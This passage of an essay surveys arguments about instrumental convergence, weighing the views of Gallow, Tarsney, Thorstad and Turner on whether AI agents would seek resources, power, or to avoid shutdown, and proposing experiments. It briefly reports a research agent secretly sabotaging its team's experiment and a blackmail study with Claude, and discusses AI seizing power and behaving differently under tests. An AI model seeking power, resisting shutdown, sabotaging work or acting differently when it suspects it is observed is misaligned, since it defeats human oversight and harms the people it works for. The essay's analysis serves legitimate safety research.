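She can still predict that H will lose two bits, because both fuels are in H, and that may be all its inhabitants need to know. But this prediction fails if she adds a world where two units of energy fall from the sky, because the agent can get that useful resource without touching H. To predict that an agent will take what people need, we have to know both that it will find something useful and that the useful thing is either something people need or in the same place as something they need.

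### The observer's uncertainty and the agent's

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows which world it is in and only the observer is unsure. The observer can work out what the agent would take in each world and weight each answer by that world's probability. If she gives P a probability of 70 percent, she should expect the agent to take the 0s with the same probability. When she knows very little, it is harder to say where these probabilities come from. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow spreads probabilities over everything an agent might want, but he knows of no natural way to spread them over the decisions it might face, so many of his results depend on which decision he stipulates.

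If the agent doesn't know which world it is in either, the observer mainly needs to know the probabilities the agent assigns to each one. Until the agent gets evidence that distinguishes P from Q, it will act the same way in both, so its ignorance can make its first moves easier to predict.

Suppose the agent slightly prefers to leave bits unburnt. It can burn one 0 in H as a test. If that yields energy, the agent is in P and burns the other 0. If not, it is in Q and burns both 1s. It therefore burns two bits in P and three in Q, an average of 2.5 if P and Q are equally likely. An agent that knew the rules would burn only two. If there is no time for a test, the agent can burn all four bits at once to be sure of two units. An agent that doesn't know what will be useful may therefore take more resources than an agent that does.

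The observer can predict that the agent will run the test, but what happens afterwards again depends on the world. She also can't count on a test, since an agent in a hurry would skip it. Good's theorem, though, implies that an agent can't expect to do worse by accepting free information, and Tarsney extends a version of this argument to improvements in reasoning that let an agent learn more from evidence it already has.

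### What random desires favour

Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion about the means on Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and randomly sets how much she values each complete way the world could turn out. The values are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it. Each complete world includes what Sia does, so two different acts never lead to the same world. So in any one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either.

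Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or more than one choice to make. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can have prize A, prize B, or a coin toss between prizes C and D, and the value of each prize is drawn from the same bell curve. She will choose the toss about 30 percent of the time and each certain prize about 35 percent. The toss is worth the average of two prizes, and an average is less likely to be extreme than a single value, so the toss is less often her best option and less often her worst.

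Sia will also tend to keep her present desires. Suppose she will soon choose between two prizes, but can first change her desires to guarantee that she takes the first. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever prize she now prefers. If she changes them, she gets an outcome that may be better or worse than both. When the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. The third bias is towards keeping choices open, for much the same reason. If Sia is offered a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one, she will turn down the first day's prize four times in five.

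Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival or resources. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she survives. All else equal, the bias towards further choices favours roulette. He also thinks Sia might leave more to chance by making herself smarter, because she can't foresee what she would then choose.

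This seems to conflict with Tarsney's argument about information, but that argument is about an agent that cares only about outcomes, which stay the same however the agent reaches them. Such an agent can learn something and ignore it without loss. Sia might value not knowing for its own sake, in which case learning would itself be a loss.

Some people suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would pursue resources anyway because they would cost it so little. He replied that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

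### Whole plans and first moves

When Gallow posted a draft on LessWrong, a commenter objected that he was comparing whole plans, although the thesis is about how plans begin. Suppose three possible plans start with buying a tool and one doesn't. Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, but there is a 75% chance that the plan Sia most prefers starts with buying the tool.

The commenter imagined an agent that makes a long series of small changes to the world and can use its first move to develop technology that makes each later change bigger. Gallow answered that more plans begin by gaining power, but that these plans also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The commenter then suggested removing chance from the example and keeping the number of actions the same, so that neither bias would apply.

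A robot on a track can show what the answer depends on. The track is marked every centimetre, and the robot has 100 moves. In each move it can stay where it is or roll 1 centimetre in either direction. It can also use its first move to fit bigger wheels, which make it roll 10 centimetres at a time. It can reach 201 marks with the small wheels, all within a metre of where it started, and 199 with the big wheels, spread over nearly 10 metres on each side.

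If each mark has an independent random value, as Gallow's method would suggest, the big wheels give no advantage, because the best mark within reach is about as likely to need small wheels as big ones. If the robot instead wants to stop as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be at any mark within 10 metres of the start, it should fit the big wheels about nine times in ten. More control over the world is useful in this case because stopping near the target is nearly as good as reaching it.

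Several commenters thought Gallow's independence assumption was unrealistic, since an agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find, and asked critics to propose a better one. Another commenter argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that actual training produces. The prediction would then depend on evidence about how developers build AI systems, and Gallow calls for more of it.

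### How strong the convergence has to be

An agent might want more resources without wanting them enough to do serious harm. Most people, for example, want money, but almost nobody tries to take over the world. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger thesis, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. On this thesis, a wide range of agents would probably pursue some means so far that their success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity.

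Radically different world models affect this strong thesis more than the weaker ones. An agent that suspects a resource is useless should still take it if that requires no sacrifice or risk, but should sacrifice or risk less to get it. So an observer could correctly predict that the agent wants more of the resource but misjudge how much it would sacrifice or risk to get it.

Thorstad thinks people often infer too much from the likelihood that AI systems will have imperfect goals. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned but no threat to humanity. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its reply ruled out giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognize a bad plan, but is weak evidence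 of how a system would act. The research agent that Lynch and colleagues tested this year secretly sabotaged its own team's experiment.

Thorstad also questions what follows from the theorems of Turner and colleagues, in which agents tend to avoid being shut down because a shutdown state leads to no other states. Suppose designers replace that state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that an agent can move between but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a capable agent would realize that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, in which case the number of states in a region is a poor guide to how attractive the region is.

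This problem is closely related to the one about the robot's track, since both depend on whether an agent values different states independently. It gets worse when the world model is unknown, because the number of states in a region depends on the agent's ontology. Two agents could therefore count different numbers of options in the same place.

Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues count reassigned rewards without showing that an agent could easily have had them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can easily describe a version of him with the opposite preference, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had it. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more reassignments that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

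Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a similar point about the Bit Universe. Designers could give the human region a high weight so that the agent would move resources into it, but the agent would still overwrite the region with 1s. Designers would also have to get the agent to value what the people there value.

### Plans that succeed

Another argument for expecting dangerous behaviour is that most plans for achieving something very hard, such as a major scientific breakthrough, would involve dangerous steps, whoever carried them out. This argument fixes one hard goal and compares the plans that would achieve it, whereas instrumental convergence compares agents with different goals.

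Suppose a courier has to get a parcel across a city by midnight. Ten routes would get her there in time, and nine of them cross private gardens. She will probably trespass if she picks one at random, but she will take the tenth if she respects the law. Now suppose a garden route gives her a 95 percent chance of arriving on time and the legal route gives her 80 percent. The layout of the city determines how much obeying the law lowers her chance of arriving on time, but not whether she will obey it. Even if every route crossed a garden, she could refuse the job.

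The world determines which plans are possible and how much success an agent must sacrifice to avoid harm, but it doesn't produce either kind of convergence alone. A prediction also needs an assumption about how the agent chooses between plans. The claim that most successful plans are dangerous needs the same assumption, because "most" depends on how likely the agent is to come up with each plan and adopt it.

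Counting plans could still be a good first guess. Almost none of the possible arrangements of the air in a room leave half of it empty, so we can safely expect air in both halves, even though a suitable machine could move it all into one. If an AI system's search for plans similarly didn't favour some successful plans over others, a count of successful plans would predict its behaviour well. But training might make the system avoid harmful plans or fail to think of them, and we would have to study the system itself to find out, because more facts about its environment won't tell us.

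### Positions that power can't rank

Most real choices involve giving up some options to get others. Tarsney's proof that power can't always rank such options uses an example with four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each.

| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome more likely |
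|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes three of the four outcomes wants protection from the bad one, while an agent that likes only one wants a better chance of getting it. More generally, ruling out an outcome is better if the agent's two middle outcomes are worth more in total than its best and worst. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals doesn't know how often this is true. If the four values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, exactly half of agents will prefer each position.

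Tarsney thinks convergence is a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can give any agent a higher expected utility. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because a small reduction in an agent's control lowers its expected utility only slightly. Most agents would therefore find it tempting, unless they already expected an excellent result without it or would have to give up a great deal to seek it.

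He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world with many powerful agents. Nobody could hope for anything like absolute power, and someone who sought power would take great risks and might have to give up other things they wanted, such as a quiet private life. Power in his sense doesn't always come at other people's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can get its way only if the others can't stop it.

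An agent that doubts its world model may have less reason to seize power than Tarsney's argument suggests. Suppose that seizing power would let it choose among three possible outcomes if the world is as it seems. But it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is in a simulation, where seizing power would leave each outcome with a one-third chance. Seizing power would then give it about a 67 percent chance of its favourite outcome. If cooperating with people would give it a 70 percent chance in both worlds, it should cooperate. If cooperation also had no effect in the simulation, cooperating would give it only about a 52 percent chance overall, and seizing power would be better.

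Tarsney notes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow points out that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. If you ask him to pick a number between one and one billion, he is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't choose either. These points are compatible because a modest probability can justify precautions even if it is far too low to support a confident prediction.

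### Where the four views disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how much probability to give strange worlds. Omohundro and Bostrom can expect agents to want matter and energy if those agents think their world probably has familiar physics. People who think the rules of a world determine what counts as a resource reply that nothing requires an agent to think so. An observer trying to predict an agent's behavior needs to know the agent's prior, even if that prior is wrong. She could learn something about it by offering the agent bets inside a game that might follow either familiar or strange rules. If the agent values every point equally and prefers one point under the familiar rules to fifty under the strange ones, it gives the strange rules a probability of less than about 2 percent. But the bets might not show how the agent thinks about its real situation, where nobody can promise it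 a reward in another world.

People also disagree about whether resources in strange worlds are merely useless or do harm. An agent can ignore the worlds where its resources fail only if the resources are merely useless there and the alternatives do no better. Researchers could test how agents respond by building games and randomly choosing whether a stockpile does nothing or brings a penalty in each. An agent that learned how often each kind of game occurred and still hoarded as much in both would be ignoring a difference that should matter to it. The test wouldn't show whether real simulators punish hoarding.

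The case for knowledge and adaptability depends on whether an agent learns which world it is in before it has to commit. A more direct test than the existing game experiments would give each player one life and a budget to spend before learning the rules. Players could buy fuel, instruments or money, and carry whatever was left into the next game. If those who bought instruments did better across many sets of rules, that would support the view that means of learning keep their value longer than other goods. If those who bought fuel did better, that would support Omohundro's view, at least for worlds like those tested.

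How much each of the four views matters also depends on what someone wants to predict. An AI system in a data centre next year will need chips and electricity, and someone will have to pay for them. Its behaviour in ordinary work is the best evidence of how much more it will try to get, and the possibility of physics changing is irrelevant to most of what it does. We have no record of civilizations deciding what to do with a galaxy, so a forecast of that decision depends much more on assumptions about the civilization's goals and its prior.

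A system's suspicion that its situation isn't real could still affect what it does in the near term. The blackmail study left this open because it didn't randomly assign Claude's beliefs about whether its situation was real. Researchers could give some copies of a system convincing evidence that they were in a simulation and others convincing evidence that they weren't, then compare how much each group tried to acquire. If the two groups behaved alike, forecasters could leave simulations out of their near-term predictions for that system. Otherwise, a test that the system recognized as a test would be a poor guide to what it would take outside one.
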